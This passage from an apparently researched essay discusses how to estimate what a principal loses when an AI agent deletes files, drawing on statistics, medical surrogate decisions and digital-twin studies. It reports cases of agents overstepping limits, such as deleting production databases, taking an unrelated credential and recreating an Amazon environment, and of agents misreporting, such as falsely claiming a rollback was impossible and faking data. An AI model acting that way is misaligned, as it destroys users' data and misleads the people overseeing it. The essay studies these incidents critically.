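No published study appears to have scored recorded runs of language-model agents against sampled goals in this way. The test by Turner and colleagues is the closest precedent, but it used simple agents in simulated rooms.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does something similar to the first step. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, in 2,211 runs. Software replayed each agent's changes on the starting state and compared them with a list of changes the user had authorised. The agent made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one example, an agent cancelled the meeting the user wanted cancelled, but also the rest of the series.

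The study measures whether agents stayed within their permissions and explicitly excludes how much harm they did. An unauthorised comment on a ticket may do the user no harm. Deleting the recordings would have passed the test if the translator had authorised the agent to delete anything in the folder. The recorded runs are public, so other researchers could try sampled goals on them. For the cancelled series, they could draw a hundred plausible requests about the next month's calendar and count how many the cancellation had made harder to fulfil.

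*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates agents' recorded runs without a list of goals. But the empowerment it measures is apparently the agent's own, so it would not show what a principal had lost.

### Random rewards count outcomes without telling them apart

The simplest way to sample goals is to give every outcome a random reward, as the gridworld experiments did. The best random score is then a poor indicator of which outcomes were lost, as the example with 999 states showed. A short calculation gives the average loss.

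Suppose there are n outcomes the translator could bring about, and each goal gives every outcome an independent reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that all the rewards are below x is xⁿ. The average value of the best one is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

If the agent removes m of the outcomes, this average falls by

m / [(n + 1)(n − m + 1)].

With 50 outcomes, losing five lowers the average from 0.980 to 0.978. The drop is the same whether the five are listening to irreplaceable interviews or setting the desktop to different shades of grey. Sampling a million goals would give a more precise estimate of the drop, but it would not help the reviewer tell the two cases apart.

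The loss also shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. If the translator could bring about 1,000 outcomes, losing five would lower the average by only about 0.000005. A reviewer could make almost any deletion look harmless by dividing the translator's life into finer outcomes, so it is better to sample tasks that somebody might want done.

### A small sample can miss the task that mattered

If the reviewer samples realistic tasks instead, the sample may miss the rare ones that need the lost recordings. Suppose 2 per cent of the tasks the translator might face need them. The chance that a sample of 30, the default number of auxiliary goals in the gridworld experiments, includes none of these tasks is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. The reviewer would therefore find no loss more often than not. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one such task, the reviewer would need to sample 149 tasks.

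| Share of tasks that need the lost item | Chance that 30 samples include none | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 59 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 149 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 2,995 |

The standard error is also misleading when a sample misses every relevant task. If all 30 losses are zero, their standard deviation and standard error are both zero, which makes the estimate look certain. The reviewer should instead report an upper limit on the share of tasks that are relevant. With none found among 30, that share could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

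Even 149 samples would include about three relevant tasks on average, too few to measure the loss well. The reviewer could instead sample the rare tasks separately, as survey researchers do with rare groups. They might draw 50 tasks that involve interview recordings and 50 that don't, then weight the average loss in each group by how common that kind of task is. If the average loss is 0.6 for recording tasks and zero for the others, and recording tasks make up 2 per cent of the total, the overall mean loss is 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012.

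That figure is correct but easy to misread, because a mean loss of 0.012 could also come from a slight inconvenience in every task. The reviewer should therefore report that about one task in fifty needs the recordings, and that those tasks have become much harder. The weighting also depends on a good estimate of that 2 per cent share, which the 100 sampled tasks can't provide because the reviewer chose how many of each kind to draw.

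### What the critique of impact measures means for a reviewer

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, criticise AUP and related methods of restraining agents. They were writing about designing agents, but most of their objections also apply to judging an action afterwards.

They point out, as Krakovna and colleagues do with their winding road, that doing nothing is not always safe. If the full disk would have stopped the translator from saving the current chapter, comparing the deletion with no action makes the agent look better than it should. The reviewer can also compare the deletion with a careful action, such as deleting only the cache. If clearing that 12 GB would have made enough room for the video, the third task scores 0.7 in both states. The deletion then gets no credit for a gain, and the decreases come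 to 0.8/3.6, or about 0.22.

Another objection is that the size of an effect doesn't show how much it matters. For example, an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The mean loss in the archive example has the same weakness because it treats every task as equally important. If checking a quotation matters five times as much as each of the other tasks, the weighted mean loss is (5 × 0.6 + 0.2)/9, or about 0.36, more than twice the unweighted figure. Somebody has to choose those weights, and a translator who chooses them after the loss may exaggerate the importance of what was lost.

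AUP predicts the effects of an action by assuming that the agent does nothing afterward. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that jumps could not plan its landing under this assumption. A reviewer would make the same mistake by assuming that the translator accepts the deletion. The score after the deletion should account for sensible responses, such as asking the editor for old drafts, and for the time and money they take.

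Where small changes can have large consequences, there is also no single answer to what would have happened without the agent. The critique favours comparing probabilities over comparing one imagined history with the real one, an idea it takes from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. In the archive example, suppose the disk had a 4 per cent chance of failing anyway before the publisher's query, and that a failure would have left the translator with the same transcripts as the deletion did. Without the deletion, the score for checking a quotation is then 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.78, so the loss is about 0.58 rather than 0.6.

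They also suggest that an agent could treat a large penalty as a reason to ask its designer for feedback. A reviewer could sensibly use the score the same way. After a large fall on one task, the reviewer can ask the translator about that task, and the answer can show whether it mattered.

### Where the goals come from

All of this requires a reasonable distribution of goals, and according to the critique, somebody still has to specify one for AUP and the future-task method. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers might learn the distribution by observing an environment, running simulations or asking many people, but they did not try to solve the problem. They warn that a wrong distribution could make a harmful plan look safe.

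A language model could write the tasks. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, partly because this needs no data about the individual. A reviewer could ask a model for several hundred things a literary translator might need to do in the next two years. The list would probably include uses the translator had never considered, which helps to find options nobody had listed. But it might repeat a few ideas in different words, so 149 tasks would not be 149 independent samples. It might also leave out whatever is unusual about this translator. The reviewer shouldn't mention the recordings in the request, because the model would then be likely to invent uses for them, as the translator might if asked a leading question.

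Work records are more specific to the individual. The reviewer could sample from the translator's emails, invoices and calendar for the three years before the deletion, which would show how often each kind of task came up. But records contain only what has already happened, so if no publisher queried a quotation in those three years, the sample will give no weight to answering such a query.

Interaction logs have the same limitation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring people's power in a deployed system partly by measuring how often they achieve the goal they are pursuing, which a company could estimate from logs. If customers found the record they wanted in 90 per cent of searches before an agent's action and 60 per cent afterwards, that would be good evidence of a loss. But the logs would not show the loss of something that nobody had searched for yet.

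Combining the two sources may help, but the estimate then depends on the proportions. Suppose none of the tasks in the work records need the recordings, but 10 per cent of the language model's tasks do. If the reviewer takes four-fifths of the sample from the records, 2 per cent of the sampled tasks will need the recordings. If the reviewer takes half from each source, 5 per cent will. The estimated loss is then two and a half times as large, though nothing about the archive has changed. The reviewer should report the result for each source as well as for the mixture.

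### Choosing the goals before seeing the result

Because the distribution has so much influence on the score, an interested party shouldn't choose it alone. The agent's developer could lower the mean loss by adding tasks that have nothing to do with audio. In the archive example, adding five tasks that the deletion didn't affect would halve the mean loss from 0.16 to 0.08, and each task could look reasonable. The translator could raise the mean loss by listing twenty kinds of radio programme.

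This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system's training, or the choice of potential goals, could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and lead to wishful thinking. Likewise, a reviewer who believes the recordings were worthless, or valuable, may find tasks that fit that belief more plausible.

One safeguard is to fix the distribution of goals in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that the probabilities of a person's goals are set before the interaction begins and don't depend on what the robot does. A company that uses agents could do the same by writing down a list of plausible future tasks, with rough frequencies, before giving an agent access to its files. It could update the list every year and keep the dated versions.

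The translator is unlikely to have such a list. After the deletion, the reviewer could ask somebody who knows the profession, but doesn't know what the agent deleted, to list the tasks and their frequencies. The reviewer would then record the number of tasks to draw, the scoring rule and any weights before estimating any scores. At that stage, the translator and the developer could each propose additions, with reasons. If they can't agree, the reviewer can calculate the loss under both lists. Suppose the recordings matter for 1 per cent of tasks on the developer's list and 10 per cent on the translator's, and those tasks lose 0.6 on average. The mean loss is then 0.006 on the developer's list and 0.06 on the translator's, because the two disagree about how often a translator needs old interviews.

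## Estimating the value from people in a similar position

Other translators who keep interview recordings know how often they go back to them. If this translator left little evidence of their own, the reviewer can ask those translators what they would do to get such recordings back. Their answers can show whether this translator's own answer is plausible, but not what this translator wanted. The reviewer can combine their answers with this translator's.

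### Partial pooling

Suppose the reviewer asks how many hours people would spend restoring recordings like the lost ones. Similar translators would spend 40 hours on average, and this one says 100. Partial pooling is a standard statistical method that moves one person's answer part of the way towards the group's average:

estimate = w × (own answer) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

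Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values among similar people, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in one person's answer. With invented values of 30 hours for τ and 60 hours for σ, w is 900/(900 + 3,600), or 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40, or 52 hours.

The translator's answer gets little weight because it is a poor measurement. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, only about 2 per cent of similar translators would spend 100 hours or more, but about 19 per cent would say they would, so most of those who give an answer that high have overestimated.

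The reviewer could estimate σ by asking several translators the same question twice, some weeks apart. τ is easy to overestimate, because answers to a survey vary more than the people do. With these numbers, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 67 hours, and a reviewer who mistook that for τ would give the translator's answer a weight of 0.56 and get an estimate of 73 hours.

The table compares partial pooling with using either figure alone. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives more weight to large errors.

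| Method | Typical error across all similar translators | Average estimate for those who would really spend 100 hours | Typical error for those translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer | 60 hours | 100 hours | 60 hours |
| The group average | 30 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours |
| Partial pooling | 27 hours | 52 hours | 49 hours |

Partial pooling has the lowest error across the group, though it is only slightly better than ignoring the translator's answer. It also has the lowest error for people who would really spend 100 hours, but their estimates would mostly fall between 28 and 76 hours. If a developer used the method to compensate a hundred such translators, nearly all of them would get too little. Their own answers would be less accurate, but too high about as often as too low.

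Partial pooling typically has a larger error than translators' own answers for those who would really spend more than about 113 hours. If hours followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a hundred translators would be that unusual. But nobody can spend less than zero hours, and a few people might spend several hundred, so a real group probably has more unusual members than the curve implies.

Better evidence from the translator would increase w. If the translator gave four answers with unrelated errors, averaging 100 hours, σ would halve to 30, w would rise to 0.5 and the estimate would be 70 hours. But four answers from someone who is still angry at the agent would probably share an error, so averaging them would help less. Evidence of what the translator did with the recordings before the deletion would be more useful than asking again.

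### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors often have to treat patients who can't communicate and left no instructions. In most US states, doctors then turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Researchers have studied how well surrogates meet this standard, so medicine offers the best evidence on estimating one person's wishes from other people.

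*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed the patient's wishes with them beforehand. A reviewer should therefore be careful about asking the translator's husband or editor what the recordings meant to the translator, even if they know the translator well.

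Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested whether a simple rule could do as well. If there is at least a 1 per cent chance that a patient will be able to reason, remember and communicate after life-saving treatment, the rule predicts that they want it. Otherwise it predicts that they don't. The rule uses only the patient's medical condition.

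The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder situations. Some situations gave no exact chance of recovery, so the researchers had to interpret words such as "unlikely" before applying the rule.

Although the rule and the surrogates are equally accurate, they may be wrong about different people. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is right about them and wrong about everyone who would want treatment. A surrogate might know that a particular patient is an exception, but the rule cannot take this into account.

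A more detailed model could identify some of the exceptions. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely want from characteristics such as age, education and religion.

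Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would further train a language model on text the patient had produced, such as social media posts. The paper describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A model trained on her writing might give them something more specific to discuss than the preferences of other women her age.

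No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how closely either kind of predictor matches patients' choices. The nearest evidence comes from the tests of language-model simulations described below, but these mostly cover survey answers and psychological experiments.

### Objections about autonomy

A predictor may be right about a patient for the wrong reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with race, age or social class. If a woman wants treatment because of her faith and a model correctly predicts her choice from her postcode, the model has not used her reason.

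One reply is that patients also have an interest in getting the treatment they would have chosen, and relatives often guess wrongly. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that surrogates often find these decisions very stressful, because they may feel solely responsible for a life-or-death guess based on limited information. Another reply draws on *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should follow that decision. Statistics about other people can help answer the factual question without settling the moral one.

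Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. They also consider giving the prediction to the surrogate as advice, or using it in place of a surrogate. The surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* would probably accept a predictor only as advice. Twenty-one of the 26 supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

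The personalised version is meant to answer the objection by using the patient's own words, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects that version too. A reviewer could run into a similar difficulty. If the translator wrote several emails about the recordings, the reviewer can read them without needing a model. If there are no such emails, the prediction of a model trained on the translator's other emails would be a guess.

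Unlike an unconscious patient, the translator can respond to the estimate. The reviewer is also estimating a past loss, not choosing a treatment, so predicting from other people's choices takes no decision away from the translator. The objection still matters when a translator has an unusual reason for valuing what was lost. If the recordings include the last interview with a friend who has died, the fact that most translators would spend only 40 hours on theirs is hardly relevant. The reviewer should check the reason and, if it is true, rely much less on the group.

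### Simulating one person with a language model

Researchers have also tried giving a language model a lot of information about a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin. In principle, a reviewer could build one from the translator's emails and ask it about the recordings, but results so far give little reason to trust its answer.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most favourable results. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and experiments. The researchers then tested whether language models could predict participants' answers without having seen them, including answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

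Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. For example, if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

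| Information about the person | Accuracy on the General Social Survey (Park and colleagues) | Closeness of answers (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation across people (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Interview | 69.4% | – | – |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | – | – |

The figures from Park and colleagues come from a revised version published in November 2026. When their participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The best simulation in the table therefore did about 92 per cent as well as the participants. But a simulation based on demographics alone scored 76 per cent by the same measure, so a high percentage doesn't show that a simulation has captured much about the individual.

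Peng and colleagues found that twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 facts such as age, income and political party. Random answers scored 0.629, so the twins' accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. The personal answers improved the correlation, but only to about 0.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall than GPT-4.1.

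The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues describe them as overly "shrunk" towards what the model would say without any personal information. Partial pooling also shrinks answers, but a reviewer can calculate by how much from its formula and check the values of τ and σ. With a digital twin, the reviewer can't tell how much of an answer came from the translator's emails and how much from the model's general picture of translators. Combining the twin's answer with a group average would then count the group twice.

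Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used the same kind of twins to recreate 12 experiments. Each experiment compared two groups of people who saw different versions of a question. In a framing experiment, the change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the twins were almost no help in predicting who would answer higher or lower (a correlation of 0.003). The median correlation of this kind was 0.028.

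Wang and colleagues calculate that even in the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, an unlimited number of twins' answers could have improved the precision of the result only about as much as interviewing 7 per cent more people. Twins may therefore reproduce people's average behaviour and still reveal very little about how one person differs from the rest.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, show how this affects unusual people. They gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each user. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error in one set-up was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest scores and 0.2 for the quarter with the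 highest. GPT-4 seems to have assumed that nearly everyone was fairly open.

Suppose a simulated version of the translator gives an answer one standard deviation above the average simulated answer. If such answers correlate at 0.20 with what people would really spend, the reviewer should raise the estimate from the group's 40 hours by only a fifth of the group's 30-hour standard deviation, to 46. The uncertainty would fall only slightly, from 30 hours to about 29.4. Choices about money may be even harder to predict, because Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of economic choices with real payments.

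### What people want and what their work requires

Translators in a similar position may keep recordings only because a contract requires it, just as a clinic might recover old patient records only to avoid a fine.

Suppose 80 of 100 similar translators keep their interview recordings for at least two years. Fifty have contracts that require this, and all of them comply. Thirty of the other 50 keep theirs anyway. If this translator has no such contract, the relevant share is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent, not 80.

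If the translator does have such a contract, the reviewer should read it to find out whether the duty covered these recordings on the day of the deletion, rather than average the requirement with anything else. If it did, the deletion left the translator unable to comply. If the two years had already passed, the contract is no reason to count the deletion as a loss. Rules on keeping records can also affect what a court presumes once the records are gone, but that is separate from what the records were worth.

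Customs give a less definite estimate of value than contracts do. If most translators in a field keep a second copy of their interviews, they probably think the interviews are worth some trouble. But some may keep copies only by default, so the reviewer could ask the translators which files they would stop copying if storage became expensive.

A custom can also bear on whether the agent acted reasonably. If translators commonly keep interviews to defend their quotations, a developer who sells an agent to translators could have learned this and made the agent ask before deleting audio. It would be fair to criticize the developer for not doing so, even if this translator did not care about the recordings. But a translator unusually attached to old drafts may have suffered a real loss that no developer could have anticipated.

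### Which people count as similar

The translator works on literature, keeps interviews, freelances and is perhaps an amateur historian. Each description puts the translator in a different group, and the groups may value recordings differently. This is the reference-class problem. As Hájek (2007) describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the probability of a thing can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency.

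*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the reference class problem, because we still have to decide which facts about the world should guide the belief. A reviewer who says "I am 60 per cent confident that the translator cared" still needs a reason for choosing the group that figure is based on.

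The choice of group can matter more than the translator's own answer. In this table the translator always says 100 hours and σ is always 60, but the reviewer uses different groups. The numbers are again invented.

| Group | Average | Real spread (τ) | Weight on the translator's answer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All literary translators | 15 hours | 20 hours | 0.10 | 24 hours |
| Translators who keep interview recordings | 40 hours | 30 hours | 0.20 | 52 hours |
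| Translators of oral history | 70 hours | 15 hours | 0.06 | 72 hours |

The translator belongs to all three groups, and the arithmetic in each row is correct. A developer would probably prefer the first row, and a translator seeking compensation would probably prefer the last.

The narrowest group does not always give the best estimate. If the reviewer can find only 12 translators of oral history, the average of their answers could easily be wrong by 18 hours, because each answer is imprecise. If the reviewer keeps narrowing the group, it eventually contains only this translator, and there is nobody left to compare them with.

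It makes more sense to choose features that affect how people use recordings, such as whether transcripts exist or whether publishers query quotations. Age and nationality are easy to look up but may have nothing to do with old interviews. For patients, Shalowitz and colleagues similarly recommend using only characteristics that the data link to treatment preferences. As with sampled goals, the reviewer should choose the group in advance and also give the results for other reasonable groups. If the results range from 24 to 72 hours, reporting that range is more honest than reporting only 52.

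A company that reviews thousands of deletions can at least check its estimates against what people later spent on recovery. It could do this separately for freelancers, large firms, people with backups and other groups, and raise its estimates for any group where they are consistently too low. This would make the estimates more accurate on average for each group, but the company still would not know which group best represents a particular translator.

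### Default rules for things nobody discussed

Courts also have to decide what people would have wanted when a contract has a gap. They often use a majoritarian default, a term that most people in the same position would have agreed to. This saves most people the trouble of writing the term down, and anyone who wants something different can say so. A reviewer could fill gaps in an agent's instructions the same way, by asking what most principals would have wanted the agent to do with files it could not recreate.

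Counting how many people prefer each option can give the wrong answer if the minority has much more to lose. Suppose answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of a principal's time, and 90 of 100 principals would therefore rather the agent deleted such files without asking. The other ten would each lose something worth $500 if it didn't ask. Asking all 100 would cost $50 in total, whereas asking nobody would cost $5,000. A sensible default is therefore for the agent to ask, although most principals would prefer that it didn't.

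In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a default that at least one side would not want, which they called a penalty default. It is meant to make people reveal important information, because they can avoid the unwelcome term only by speaking up. One of their examples was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The mill's owners could not recover the profits they lost through the delay, because they had not told the carrier that the mill would stand idle. This rule gives customers who expect unusually large losses a reason to mention them in advance.

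A similar rule for AI agents might bar principals from complaining about lost files unless they had told the agent that the files mattered. This would work for a translator who knew that a publisher was about to check the quotations. It would work badly for unnamed options, because people can't warn an agent about a use they haven't thought of. But the agent has a list of the files it is about to delete. A default rule that held the developer responsible for any deletion the agent didn't ask about would give the developer a reason to make the agent show the principal that list first.

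## How developers, operators and agents explain losses away

A rule that holds developers responsible for what their agents delete also gives them a reason to argue that the loss was small. The operator, who set the agent to work and gave it access, may have to answer to customers or an insurer. The agent will also write an explanation if asked. A self-serving explanation can still be true, so the reviewer should note what each party stands to gain and check its explanation against the record.

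### Developers and hosts

Developers want customers to keep trusting their product, so they tend to stress that the data came back and that the fault is fixed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database unacceptable, but he also said Replit had a "one-click restore", according to The Stack. The restore worked, but Replit's agent had told Lemkin that it wouldn't, and a user who believed the agent would have had no reason to try it.

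The Stack defended Replit more strongly than Masad did. It called Lemkin's application a "pet project" and suggested that he hadn't read the documentation, which said that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against it, but that passage describes a development environment, and he had lost what he regarded as live data. Replit began separating development and live databases automatically only after the incident. A new application can also hold older records, and Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* describes the 1,206 executive records as months of data curation. Whether they were disposable depends on whether SaaStr had another copy.

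Railway explained the PocketOS deletion by saying that the agent's request had a valid credential, so the system executed it like any other. That explains why the deletion went through, but not why Railway allowed it without a delay. Abdelwahab concedes that the company's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, while the API gave them none. He also writes that Railway's philosophy has always been that every action can be undone, which the missing delay contradicts.

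He adds that PocketOS is running again "with all their data". But its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings, which restoring the data couldn't undo. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written before the recovery, Crane also expected to spend weeks sorting out newer customers, whom the payment company was still billing although their accounts had vanished. The recovery may have shortened that work.

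Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether customers could limit what a Railway credential was allowed to do. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab says they could limit it to one project or environment, though Railway's process for creating credentials made it easy to end up with one that had full access. A reviewer could settle this with an archived copy of the page for creating credentials, or of that week's documentation, without judging which man is more trustworthy.

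### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon was both developer and operator when one of its cloud services failed in December 2025, because its engineers were using Kiro, a coding agent Amazon makes. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that the engineers had let Kiro make changes and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that any tool or person could have caused the same problem.

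These accounts are compatible. The environment would not have been deleted if the agent had had narrower permissions or had chosen a smaller repair. As Gizmodo points out, a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. The dispute over a second incident is about which part of Amazon it affected. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud division "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

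Amazon sells Kiro, and its leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so its explanation should be checked but not dismissed. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that access had been too loose but also weakens the charge of user error. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools previously had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. If so, the engineers may have been following the company's own rules.

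The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. An Amazon engineer might be in that position, depending on who set the permissions. Amazon did not disclose this in its post, but the company's internal report on the outage, which The Decoder mentions, might include it.

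Amazon also played down the harm, saying that the service only helps customers track their spending, that the outage affected one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The lack of inquiries is weak evidence of little harm, because customers may have tried again the next day. Still, neither Amazon nor GeekWire mentions any lost customer data, so there is no sign that the outage permanently closed off an option for anyone.

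### Operators

An operator whose customers are angry has a reason to blame its suppliers. Crane blamed Cursor and especially Railway, and had contacted lawyers. He wrote that PocketOS had created the credential only to manage web addresses and had no warning that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab supports this part of Crane's explanation, confirming that the credential had the widest possible access and that the process for creating it didn't make the right choice obvious.

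Crane's post has less about PocketOS's own part in the loss. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane considered the warning buried. The Daily WTF went further, saying the team had turned off Cursor's protections. According to its article, a human must approve an agent's use of another company's connector in Cursor, unless the user has exempted that connector. But Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a command that went straight to Railway's API, so that protection may not have applied.

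The Daily WTF also observes that people who turn off protections can get away with it for a while. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster and called it the normalization of deviance. NASA had repeatedly found damage to the seals in its rocket boosters, but each shuttle came back safely, and NASA came to accept damage that had once seemed alarming. Calling PocketOS or Amazon an example would require evidence of earlier risky runs that ended well. According to The Decoder, one senior Amazon employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which is suggestive, but the published accounts describe only the failures and not any earlier successes.

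Grigorev blamed himself for the deletion at DataTalks.Club and gave details that made him look worse. Claude had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Later, the agent announced that it would use the destroy command, and he let it continue. He had two chances to prevent the loss, so he is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. But the command was so dangerous because the agent had unpacked the old archive, which he hadn't noticed.

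People seldom blame themselves falsely, so Grigorev's admission is more credible than a denial would be, but it doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. He also teaches courses on building with AI, which may give him a reason to blame the accident on how he used the tool.

### Explanations that recur

None of these companies argued that nobody had asked for the data to be kept, which would have sounded absurd about a live database. The closest they came was pointing out that the deletion command was valid. In the case of the translator's recordings, though, the obvious defence would be that nobody had asked for them to be kept. That is true of every unnamed option, however valuable, so it can't help a reviewer tell valuable options from worthless ones. It may still be relevant to whether the agent should have known better.

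| Explanation | What the reviewer can check | What it leaves open even if true |
|---|---|---|
| The data came back | When it came back, whether anything was missing, and who needed it in the meantime | What people lost while they waited |
| The user was careless | Which warnings the user saw, and whether they could have stopped the agent | What the lost material was worth |
| Nobody asked for it to be kept | Whether the agent showed anyone a list before deleting | Whether anybody valued it |
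| It was only a test | Whether the contents existed anywhere else | Whether the contents were as disposable as the software |

### Two confessions

The best-known explanations by agents overstated the losses. Lemkin's agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. According to Slashdot, it also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from nothing, he could have lost the recoverable data for good.

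The agent's account of the deletion is also confusing. In messages that 80 Level quotes, it claimed to have run a database command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. If the database was already empty, that command can't have emptied it. An earlier command may have done so, or the agent's queries may have failed while the data was still there. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data, but only a log would show which command did it.

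Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim rather than rely on it. Crane, who was less sceptical, asked Cursor why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". Futurism warned that Crane's story relied heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

A reviewer could check parts of that reply against the session record, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The record would not show whether the agent really "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the test system, unless the agent had written the guess down beforehand.

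The agent's list of failings in its reply also omits what may be the most worrying thing it did. According to Crane, it went looking for a credential and took one from an unrelated file. The agent calls deleting a volume the most irreversible action possible, though Railway recovered the data. The rule it quotes against destructive commands is about Git, not cloud storage.

### Confessing to faults the agent did not cause

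Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to false accusations in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Each of the 365 tasks began with correct work, which the agent had either just done and checked itself or taken over with saved evidence to support it. The agent later received a message blaming the work for a problem. It couldn't access the facts that would have cleared the work, which were, for example, on a provider's private dashboard. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

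The researchers measured harm by replaying a fixed set of later events and counting the failures. In one task, the events were 60 attempts to connect securely to a website.

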